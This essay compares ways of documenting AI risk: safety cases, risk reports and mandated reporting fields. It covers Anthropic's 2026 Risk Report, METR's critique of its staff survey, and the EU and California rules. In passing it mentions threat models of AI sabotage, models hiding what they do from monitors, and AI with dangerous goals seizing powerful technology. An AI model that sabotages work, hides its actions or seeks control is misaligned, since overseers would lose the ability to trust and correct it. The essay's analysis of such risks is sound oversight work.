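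The goal of the search affects how much a reader should learn from its result. Suppose again that the reader starts with a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, and then reads "We found no catastrophic hazard". Suppose also that a team trying to break the system would find a real hazard 80% of the time, that a team collecting support would find one 20% of the time, and that neither would report a hazard in a safe system. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2 = 5 in favor of safety if it comes from the first team, and 1/0.8 = 1.25 if it comes from the second. The reader's estimate that the system is unsafe falls to about 2% in the first case but only to about 8% in the second.

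A reader needs to know what the team was trying to do and how hard it tried. The remedy safety engineers use is to list defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, but these only help if the people writing them would be pleased to find a good one.

The bias may also affect the reviewer. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes* (2014), Andrew Rae attributes to Leveson the view that regulators gradually adopt the mindset of whoever presents the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin replies by asking why, if the bias is so serious, it doesn't cripple civil aviation, where the American regulator lets engineers approve designs on its behalf. The question is fair, but civil aviation is a weak counterexample because those engineers largely check designs against fixed rules, while Leveson's complaint concerns arguments that the developer is free to construct.

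A contributor to another discussion on the list, *Measurement + Control*, makes a better defence of safety cases. Anyone who has to demonstrate safety will be biased towards finding it, whatever method they use, and writing the reasons down at least lets other people challenge them. The contributor wishes fewer safety cases were written after the fact, and admits that the reply "But that's not proper use of safety cases" becomes less convincing each time someone has to use it.

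### Fantasy documents and walruses in the Gulf

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knew how to handle, including a large oil spill, a nuclear war and the evacuation of Long Island after a reactor accident. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he called such plans "fantasy documents". The planners had little or no experience of the event, so they claimed it resembled something familiar. Oil companies knew how to clean up small spills, and they planned to clean up enormous ones the same way, with more boats. The plans were of little practical use, but they persuaded regulators and the public that experts could handle these disasters, so the activity could go ahead.

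Many of the planners Clarke describes believed their plans, so a reader can't detect a fantasy document by looking for signs of bad faith.

Eleven years later, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, a House subcommittee examined a set of plans that fit his description well. They set out how five companies would deal with a large spill in the Gulf of Mexico. At a hearing on 15 June, the subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, said that the plans of BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell were about 90% identical. All but Shell's listed walruses, which live in the Arctic, among the wildlife to protect. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, conceded that this was an embarrassment. BP's plan and two of the others also gave a telephone number for a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. The plans shared so much text because the same Texas contractor, The Response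 Group, had prepared them.

This is a very clear failure of the substitution test. You could replace one company's name with another's and change almost nothing else. The passage on walruses would fit the coast of Alaska better than the Gulf, which has no walruses.

Some of the overlap was reasonable, because companies that drill in the same sea and hire the same clean-up boats should describe them in the same way. The walruses matter as a sign that nobody who knew the Gulf had read the list carefully. A more competent copyist would have removed them, but the plans would have been no more useful during a spill.

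The substitution test would not have caught the more serious fault. On paper, BP was prepared for a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day, a precise figure specific to its own operations. The blown-out well released roughly 60,000 barrels a day at first, about a quarter of that, and oil still reached the shores of several states.

AI developers also have to plan for events they have never experienced. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, part of the argument about novel attacks is that the developer can take the system offline in an emergency. Until somebody rehearses this, readers can't tell whether it would work. They could judge the claim if the developer reported how long a shutdown drill took, which business customers lost service and what went wrong.

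### Asking what the document changed

The critics' complaints suggest a different test from checking slots, which is to ask what the developer did differently because it wrote the document. For example, the writers may have found an access route without a filter, which the company then closed, or a test result may have delayed a launch by three weeks. A team that treats the document as a formality will have few such examples, and inventing them is risky because colleagues know whether the launch was late. If a 200-page document records no change to the system or its use, either the system was already in excellent shape or the writers didn't look very hard for problems.

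Readers can also check who contributed. At an AI company, the equivalent of the Nimrod's ground crew would be the people who watch the monitoring alerts, answer abuse reports and manage the contractors' accounts. They know which filters staff switch off when traffic is heavy. If the safety team wrote the document without them, it probably describes the system as designed rather than as used, which was one of Haddon-Cave's objections to safety cases for ageing aircraft.

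Neither check is decisive. A developer can make a trivial change just to report it, and a company that built its system carefully from the start may have little to fix. A change is stronger evidence if the developer had to give something up to make it.

### Repair or abolition

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to bring it about. It claims that the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the crash, which is a stronger conclusion than the investigator, Haddon-Cave, drew. He held that a Nimrod safety case written with proper skill and care would have caught the fire risk and prevented the loss, and in 2017 he still called the method "invaluable".

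He proposed keeping the method but changing how people use it. He wanted one concise case for each type of aircraft, covering its whole life and backed by a single register of risks. The regulator or the armed services would write it, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Because no system is absolutely safe, Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid similarly thought the writers of a case should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they still need to act.

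The British government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which was formed in 2010 after the Review. The proposed new name was one of the four the government rejected. The MAA's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, *MASSC*, calls the approach good practice because it puts the onus on the operator, who understands the system.

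That reasoning doesn't apply neatly to AI. Haddon-Cave wanted to move responsibility for the safety case from the manufacturer to the people who operate the aircraft and live with the risk. A company that builds an AI model usually operates it too, so a safety case written in-house is also the manufacturer's. The people writing it know the system better than outsiders would, but they are less independent of those who want to launch it. His advice on brevity applies more easily, although a short document can also be generic.

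### Whether safety cases improve safety

Both sides argue from selected examples. Investigators read the Nimrod safety case closely because the aircraft exploded, but a mediocre safety case for a machine that never fails doesn't get a public review. Accidents can therefore show how the method goes wrong, but not how often. Defenders of safety cases point to successes instead. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, observes that the major accidents that used to recur in the North Sea oil industry have stopped since safety cases were introduced. But equipment, training and regulators may also have improved over that period, and without a comparison with similar oilfields that kept the old rules, nobody can tell how much safety cases contributed.

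In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on the method themselves, call the evidence for its value "poor". They identify a 2017 review by Rinehart as the main work on effectiveness, and note that it relies entirely on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They regard other publications, which describe successful large projects that used safety cases, as little more than detailed anecdotes. All three work at York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious motive to understate the evidence.

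Habli and colleagues reject some of the criticism, such as the claim that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, but they take the concern about confirmation bias seriously. They think safety cases should be compared with alternatives, such as strict, detailed standards for each industry, rather than judged on whether they "work", because a company could have spent the same money on another safety activity. A controlled experiment would mean carrying out the same expensive assurance work twice on one system, and few managers would pay for that. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to observe how engineers use safety cases in practice and to test rival explanations of what the documents do, including unflattering ones.

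Hospitals offer some evidence of this kind, because safety cases are new there. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and suggested that healthcare organisations should use safety cases to set out their risks rather than as a regulatory tool to demonstrate acceptable safety. Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied clinical teams that tried safety cases at several sites. Writing the cases helped the teams notice hazards they had overlooked, but it took up scarce time and skill, and front-line staff couldn't fix some of the hazards. A case study like this can't establish whether fewer patients came to harm.

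## The case for reporting risks and evidence instead of arguing for safety

Trying to prove a system safe may distort the search for evidence. As one remedy, Ryan Greenblatt proposes in an essay for Redwood Research that AI companies publish what they know about the risks, including whatever looks bad for them, without having to conclude that anything is safe. On this view, a document is generic if it doesn't help readers estimate the risk better, even if its argument is coherent. Anthropic published something close to such a report in February 2026. METR then reviewed one short part of it and found that specific facts about a named model supported the conclusion much less than they seemed to.

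### What Greenblatt wants in a risk report

Most items on Greenblatt's list of contents are things companies would prefer to keep quiet. The list includes incidents, broken commitments, mistakes that could raise the risk later if nobody corrects them, and interviews with employees about the risks they see and the capabilities they expect.

A risk report is supposed to include everything significant, and outsiders can sometimes check later whether it did. If a leak reveals that staff knew in March about an unguarded access route, readers can see whether the company's April report mentioned it.

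Greenblatt favors reporting risks and evidence partly because he doesn't expect companies to write serious safety cases against the risks that worry him most, so readers will have to rely on the underlying evidence anyway. People also disagree widely about how dangerous powerful AI is, and a reader who rejects one premise of a safety case may get little from the rest of it. With raw evidence, that reader can apply their own assumptions. Greenblatt also doesn't think it's enough to check that a company followed its safety policy, because he considers current policies extremely weak and vague.

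Greenblatt also worries that writing a safety case biases the researchers, much as Leveson argued about engineers in other industries. He adds that an AI company would very likely carry on even if its staff couldn't write a good safety case. Where a regulator can refuse a licence, managers have some reason to look for weaknesses before the regulator does. Without that threat, a company can avoid the embarrassment of a frank safety case by writing a flattering one, and it faces no penalty for doing so.

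Suppose a team has a week left before a release. It could rerun a reassuring test with more samples or investigate a dozen transcripts in which the model seemed to hide what it was doing. Rerunning the test would strengthen a safety case, while investigating the transcripts might invalidate it. A risk report should present the transcripts near the front, whatever the investigation finds.

### The burden of proof

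Greenblatt addresses the obvious objection that developers should have to show their systems are safe, and that requiring only a report of the evidence seems to relieve them of that burden. The objection is also political. Evidence will be thin, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would count against them. The same facts may be described as "the company can't show that this is safe", which sounds like a reason to stop, or as "nobody has found compelling evidence of danger", which sounds like permission to continue.

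He agrees that the burden belongs on developers, but he doubts that a failed safety case would make anyone act. He expects companies under pressure to produce bad safety cases, and he doesn't think complaints about their quality will be compelling enough to force a strong response. Meanwhile, employees would have spent less time looking for signs of risk.

He still sees a role for safety cases. He thinks a developer should announce when it can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. It could also include a safety case in the risk report, where outside experts with no financial ties to the company would criticise it along with the rest of the report. Ideally, he would have such experts write the report themselves.

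This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A board deciding whether to release a model needs somebody to weigh the evidence, and a report of Greenblatt's kind needn't do that. Such a report also needs as much detail about the search for problems as a safety case does.

Greenblatt is open to requiring the full version only once AI can speed up algorithmic progress by about half, or could reasonably fill some entry-level technical jobs of 2024, but he wants companies to start practising now. One reader, commenting on a copy of the Redwood Research essay, thought companies could use such imprecise triggers to delay for a long time. The reader also asked how anyone would measure algorithmic progress.

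### Would a new name change anything?

Another reader, commenting under the essay on Redwood Research's site, doubted that the framing would have much effect. Calling the document a risk report won't give researchers enough incentive to describe an extremely dangerous capability if they are reluctant to describe it in a safety case. The same managers would presumably approve either document, and the same journalists would read it.

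Greenblatt concedes that strong pressure to play down concerns could remain under his proposal. But unlike a safety case, which is complete once its argument for safety holds, a risk report must contain the strongest evidence on both sides. An employee whose manager wants to cut an awkward paragraph can cite that requirement. This is a modest advantage, and it depends on an employee being willing to object.

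The consequences of a document probably matter more than whether it is called a safety case or a risk report. In a discussion of the Redwood Research essay, a reader observed that the situation is quite different if someone evaluates the safety cases and can delay research when safety is in doubt. The reader was less sure how risk reports would connect to regulation.

### How Anthropic treats each threat

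Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, was the first that the company published under version 3 of its safety framework. It covers four threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. The authors treat each threat in roughly the same order, which the part on known weapons illustrates well:

- **Threat model.** An individual or small group with modest resources uses a model to obtain a chemical or biological weapon.
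- **Relevant models.** The analysis covers Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable of those with weaker protections.
- **Capabilities.** Anthropic lists tests of how far each model can help with such a weapon.
- **Safeguards.** These include filters that block dangerous answers in real time, and payments of up to $45,000 to outsiders who find a new, general way around them.
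- **Overall risk.** Anthropic rates the risk that remains, then sets out its plans and compares its practice with what it recommends for the whole industry.

The overall rating has two parts. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose five companies offer chatbots that are equally useful to a poisoner. Each could truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, because the poisoner would use one of the other four. All five could publish the same sentence while the danger was serious, so a rating of marginal risk alone can easily be generic. A company that also has to rate absolute risk can't discount the danger on the grounds that other companies' chatbots pose it too.

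In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", and new weapons "low" with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic's risk report contains a safety case, much as Greenblatt suggested. Anthropic disclosed that one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from its biological-weapons filters. It also disclosed that it had given less priority to a planned form of monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough, and that it was still significantly uncertain how much risk its stronger models posed. Someone writing only a safety case would have had little reason to volunteer any of this. But Anthropic also argues for its conclusions in the sabotage part, which it builds from numbered claims. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't commit sabotage,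 and says it has made one. The report was still incomplete, because Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms.

The weapons tests also show that two equally precise results can differ in how informative they are. On a virology test with images, human experts scored 22.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Anthropic's comparison figure for less protected models is 39.7%, from the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models in both groups beat the experts, so beating the experts can't show which models need the stronger protections. Anthropic acknowledges that it reports this figure only to track the trend. Results on four laboratory-related tasks from a different benchmark do separate the two groups, because Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four and Sonnet 4 on none.

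### Five pages on automated research

Anthropic devoted 45 pages to sabotage and only five to the risks of automated research. AI could take over most research and development, including research on AI itself. Progress might then become fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or AI systems with dangerous goals might gain control of powerful technology.

The argument is that Opus 4.6 can't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it can't automate the company's AI research. Anthropic understands AI research better than any other field and uses it as an early proxy for the others. The conclusion is that the risk from automated research in any field is very low. The last column below shows how each of the five sources of evidence given about the model's abilities bears on the argument.

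| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public benchmark | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average | Some support, but with no stated pass mark |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most | None, since the test has little room left to register improvement |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability | Slightly against |
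| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold | The main support |
| Estimates of the pace of progress | Fairly steady for about a year, with low confidence | Some support |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the third result, which fell on the wrong side of a threshold set by the test's designer. It also admitted that entry-level ability was harder to rule out than for earlier models. Because most of the tests were no longer informative, the conclusion depended mainly on what sixteen employees thought.

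### METR's review questions

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses each major claim in three ways. Adequacy of information is whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities that it could easily have resolved by sharing more. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is as confident as the evidence warrants. Agreement is whether METR itself agrees with the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

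METR then grades each problem by its effect on the main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue probably would.

METR may agree with a report for reasons the developer never mentioned, so its agreement doesn't count in the report's favor. METR found no critical issues, but it explained that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would probably have graded some issues as critical if the answers hadn't been good enough. A reader who sees only the grade "significant" could therefore overestimate how well the report held up on its own.

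Separating the questions also showed the weak step in Anthropic's argument. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and that the overall risk was very low, but it marked itself "uncertain" about whether being unable to fully automate research is enough to make the risk low.

### The sixteen answers

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%.

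An employee who thought the chance was 2% would have ticked that box, and so would one who thought it was 40%. If all sixteen employees ticked it, the likelihood ratio between those two states of opinion would be:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{all tick "unlikely"} \mid \text{each believes } 2\%)}{P(\text{all tick "unlikely"} \mid \text{each believes } 40\%)} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

The survey could help rule out the view that the model would probably succeed, but it couldn't distinguish a remote chance of success from one a little under 50%. A rating of "very low" depends on that distinction. METR graded this as a significant issue and recommended adding either another option, such as a chance below 1%, or a blank where staff could write any percentage.

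Anthropic could correctly reply that a model with a 40% chance of being able to do an entry-level job would have a smaller chance of being able to automate all of the company's research. But readers need to know how much smaller, and they can't work that out from the survey.

A unanimous first round might have shown more, because staff opinions vary. Suppose staff estimates were scattered around 40%, with three in ten above 50%. The chance that sixteen such people would all tick "unlikely" is $0.7^{16}$, or about 0.3%, so unanimity would have been good evidence that staff were more sceptical than this. But five of Anthropic's sixteen respondents first gave answers that implied a higher chance.

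Anthropic disclosed those five answers in the system card for Opus 4.6. Its staff had followed up with the five and concluded that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the risk report, Anthropic wrote only that no participant believed the model met the threshold. That was incomplete, and it was also inaccurate because one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR pointed out that the accurate summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

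The follow-up could also correct mistakes in only one direction, because nobody went back to the other eleven of the sixteen people. If five could misread the question, some of those eleven may have misread it too, and one may have ticked "unlikely" while believing that the model could do the job. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, and it graded the possible bias as minor.

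METR had similar reservations about the survey's wording. The title referred to "ASL 4", a stricter level of protection in Anthropic's framework, and according to the opening line, staff's answers would help to rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff who read the heading knew which answer their employer expected. METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues.

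METR had more serious doubts about the staff's calibration. It has run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and these made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. The staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity are another reason for doubt, because they ran from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread may reflect different jobs, but a range that wide would also appear if people were mostly guessing.

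Anthropic called the document a risk report and promised to assess risk, but the people who designed the survey, its main piece of evidence, framed their question around what they expected the model to lack. In this instance, Greenblatt's commenter was right that a new name doesn't change the habit of arguing for safety. But Anthropic also published an unfavourable test score in the same table, which is the kind of disclosure Greenblatt hoped for.

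The survey passage does well on the substitution test. It names the model, the number of respondents, the job, the time limit and the model's particular shortcomings, and much of it would be false of a model other than Opus 4.6. But it still doesn't distinguish well between a system that is far from dangerous and one that is fairly close. Anthropic mentioned the 50% mark, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem without help. A reader can catch it by asking what the respondents would have answered if the risk had been several times higher.

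### The steps after the survey

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, as METR observed, AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing researchers entirely. It might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only choose the overall direction. Second, the weaknesses that Anthropic's staff identified don't rule this out. Staff said Opus 4.6 couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities, but people would still do much of that work in METR's scenario.

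The other gap is that Anthropic used AI research as a proxy for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that automation would become dangerous in AI research first, but it wanted an explicit argument. Anthropic could, for example, have compared the model with human experts in several fields, or reported what specialists found when they tried to automate their own work. As written, the claim is an assumption that any developer could make about any model.

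### Right for other reasons

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. But in the summary of its original review (published with the full documents in METR, 2026), it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had to rely on the report alone. It based its agreement mostly on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important scientific field.

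A company that tossed a coin to choose between "low" and "high" would publish the correct rating about half the time, and its readers would learn nothing from it. Anthropic's staff did far more than toss a coin, but if readers believe a report's conclusion because of what happened after publication, the report still deserves little credit for their being right. Somebody who had to decide in February whether to object to Opus 4.6 also had no access to the evidence from months of public use that later reassured METR.

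The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Evidence from public use is probably more informative about automated research than about sabotage, because a laboratory that had automated drug discovery would want to publicize it, while successful sabotage may go unnoticed.

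### What Anthropic changed

METR wrote two versions of its review of the research section. One reviewed the text as it stood in April. The other assumed that Anthropic would correct the text by making clear that one respondent never directly answered and by adding "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey had asked about. When METR (2026) published both versions on 8 May, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report.

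With those corrections, METR no longer had complaints about the adequacy of the information. All its significant complaints about rigour remained, because the corrections would describe the survey more accurately without changing its results, and fifteen answers of "below 50%" and one missing answer don't show whether the figure is 2% or 40%.

Anthropic made larger changes in its next risk report, in August. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), it introduced CoBench, a test of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that its model Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the rest, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Readers can see how far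 Model 2 is from that mark and track the gap in later reports, which they couldn't do with a rating of "unlikely". Differences of a few points may not mean much, though, because the newer Mythos 5 scored only 50.3%.

Anthropic also used a threshold that addresses METR's point about partial automation. The company now asks whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, which could happen while people still work in its laboratories. It also looked at several other fields, including biotechnology, energy and semiconductors, so it no longer relied entirely on AI research as a proxy. Some of this evidence was very thin. For robotics, Anthropic had only one interviewee, who estimated that AI had sped up research by 10%.

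In August, Anthropic also corrected one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web attributed the change to the contractor platforms, not the survey. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In February, Anthropic had described the same problem in the text but still rated the risk from automated research "very low", without the caveats it attached to the other three threats.

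## The case for standard reporting requirements

Anthropic chose to put the five awkward survey answers in its system card for Opus 4.6 and leave them out of its risk report. Supporters of standard reporting requirements want to take such decisions away from developers. Every developer would fill in the same fields in the same document, including the awkward ones, and readers could see which fields a developer had skipped. On this view, a document is generic if it leaves required fields empty or fills them in without answering the question.

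### Why a blank field is informative

When a detail is optional, readers can't learn much from its absence. Suppose that 10% of deployments are unsafe and that developers may choose whether to compare their model with human experts. If developers of safe systems publish the comparison 60% of the time and developers of unsafe ones 20% of the time, the comparison is missing for 40% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. Its absence therefore raises the reader's estimate that a system is unsafe from 10% to about 18%.

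Now suppose a rule requires the comparison, and 95% of developers with safe systems publish it, while 50% of those with unsafe systems do. The ratio for a missing comparison falls to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the reader's estimate that the system is unsafe rises to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general, because a rule removes most of the innocent explanations for a missing comparison, such as the developer not having thought of it or not having had room for it.

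Developers often leave optional fields blank. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards, the short documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. Few of those models could cause a catastrophe, so the study provides little direct evidence about frontier developers, but it does show developers skipping the sections where they were most likely to have to admit shortcomings.

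Standard fields also let readers compare companies. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported results on versions of the same virology test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* that Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company omitted something that a competitor had published, so all three could evidently have reported more.

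*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) applies common questions more broadly. Its indicators cover whether a developer discloses how it numbers versions, whether it keeps a change log, what its top distribution channels are and how much people use each. The answers would help a reader work out which access routes a safety claim should cover. But a developer could list its top channels accurately and still omit an internal platform for contractors, the kind of route Anthropic overlooked in February.

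### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement begins a year later.

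Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. The report has to include:

- each version on the market or in use, and how the versions differ in their safeguards and risks
- the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts
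- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with the tasks, the scoring method, how testers drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how people scored
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- the limitations of each safeguard
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using one

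Most of these fields would be hard to fill with generic text. The samples have to be random, so a developer can't pick five transcripts in which the model behaves well. The first field deals with pairs like Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The "Reasons for proceeding" part is the closest to a safety case. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also describe how it decided to proceed, whether outsiders influenced the decision, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

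That last requirement is probably the best defence against generic text in either the European or the Californian rules. The developer of Kestrel, the imaginary assistant from the cyber template, might write that its argument fails if customers can retrain the model, if a later version scores 14 or more out of 40, or if someone publishes a much better method of drawing out hacking ability. Each of these could happen, and an outsider could recognise at least the first. The developer could instead write "if new information comes to light", but a reader could see at once that this applies to any argument. A developer who can't name any condition that would undermine its argument probably doesn't know what the argument depends on.

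The drafters seem to have thought this part especially important. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim version that gives the reasons for proceeding and explains any way in which the model changes the wider risk landscape.

The Code still leaves room for vagueness. Developers may express a risk estimate as a single word, such as "moderate", and smaller companies may give less detail. The Code also uses the word "appropriate" throughout. Its glossary defines this as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose, so readers can still disagree about what is suitable.

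### What California requires

California's SB 53 is a law, so developers can't opt out of it, but it requires much less information. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must contain the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

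Most of these details, such as the list of languages, would be the same if the model were dangerous.

Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their own safety framework. These summaries are more useful, but the law doesn't specify what they must contain. "We assessed the model for catastrophic risk under our framework and found the risk acceptable" arguably covers the first two items. The section doesn't require a score, a human baseline, a sample of the model's output or a condition that would change the conclusion.

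California relies more on a rule against deception. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, legislators added this exemption by amendment and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

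The rule discourages developers from lying about a test score but gives them no reason to publish one. A cautious lawyer might even replace "9 out of 40" with "below our threshold", because a precise number is easier to prove wrong. A generic statement still carries some legal risk, because it can mislead. "We filter all dangerous requests" would be misleading if the developer knew that one access route had no filter. A developer who had honestly overlooked the route could plead good faith, but would still have to show that the statement was reasonable.

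Required fields and a rule against false statements therefore work better together. The fields make developers commit to specifics, and the rule penalises them for making those specifics up. California has the rule but asks for few informative specifics, while the EU Code asks for many, and the Commission can check them. Since August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*).

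### Which documents the public can see

The EU's AI Office receives far more information than the public does.

| Document | What the authorities receive | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| EU safety framework | Full text | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| EU Model Report | Full text, with redactions only where national security law requires them | A summary, on the same condition, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards |
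| California safety framework | The public version | The framework, with any redactions described and justified |
| California transparency report | The public version | The report, with any redactions described and justified |
| California summaries of risk from internal use | A summary about every three months | Nothing |

The public summary of a Model Report doesn't have to include the reasons for proceeding or the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. A developer could complete every field in the full report and still publish a summary that could have come from any other company. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a generic summary that the full report is generic too.

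Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of a safeguard's weaknesses would help an attacker. Disclosing the conditions under which a developer would reconsider its safety argument is less risky. For example, few attackers would benefit from learning that the argument assumes customers can't retrain the model, but customers and researchers could watch for changes that make retraining possible.

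California handles redactions better. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

### The STREAM standard

Neither set of rules specifies exactly how a developer should report a particular test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard that does so for benchmarks (sets of test questions) about chemical and biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

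STREAM has 28 criteria, which cover the threat that a test addresses, how the test was designed and marked, how testers drew out the abilities of the model being tested, the results, the comparison with people, and what the developer concluded. At most 23 apply to any one evaluation because some are alternatives. For example, one set is for tests marked by people and another is for tests marked by a model. Meeting the minimum for a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the fuller version earns a whole point.

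McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by avoiding vague prompts that almost any sentence would satisfy, such as whether the report describes how the designers developed the test. Instead, they asked what experience the question-writers had in the field and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. A developer can still answer these questions badly, but it's hard to answer them without giving a fact.

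Thresholds are a good example. At minimum, the developer must state whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must also give the scores that would count as strong evidence either way, explain why, and state whether it set them before or after running the test. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a hypothetical developer registered in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out expert-level help with laboratory problems. The claim would be much weaker if the developer had set that threshold after seeing a score of 58%.

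The developer has to report everything in one document. It gets no credit for human scores published in a benchmark's own paper unless it repeats them. By the same principle, Anthropic's system card couldn't have made up for the five answers missing from its risk report. If a detail would help someone build a weapon, the developer can instead give it to an independent body, which publicly confirms that it has seen the detail.

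Other standards cover some points in more detail than STREAM. STREAM calls for developers to state which version of the model they tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also calls for them to state whether that version differs from the one they released, and whether they ran evaluations on earlier versions without reporting them. This last disclosure addresses the problem of a developer running a test three times and reporting only the pass.

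STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a worthless test. Readers would at least have enough information to see that it was worthless.

### How three system cards scored

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before the standard existed. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts usually graded each test separately, then all three authors settled disagreements and sent their grades to the companies for comment.

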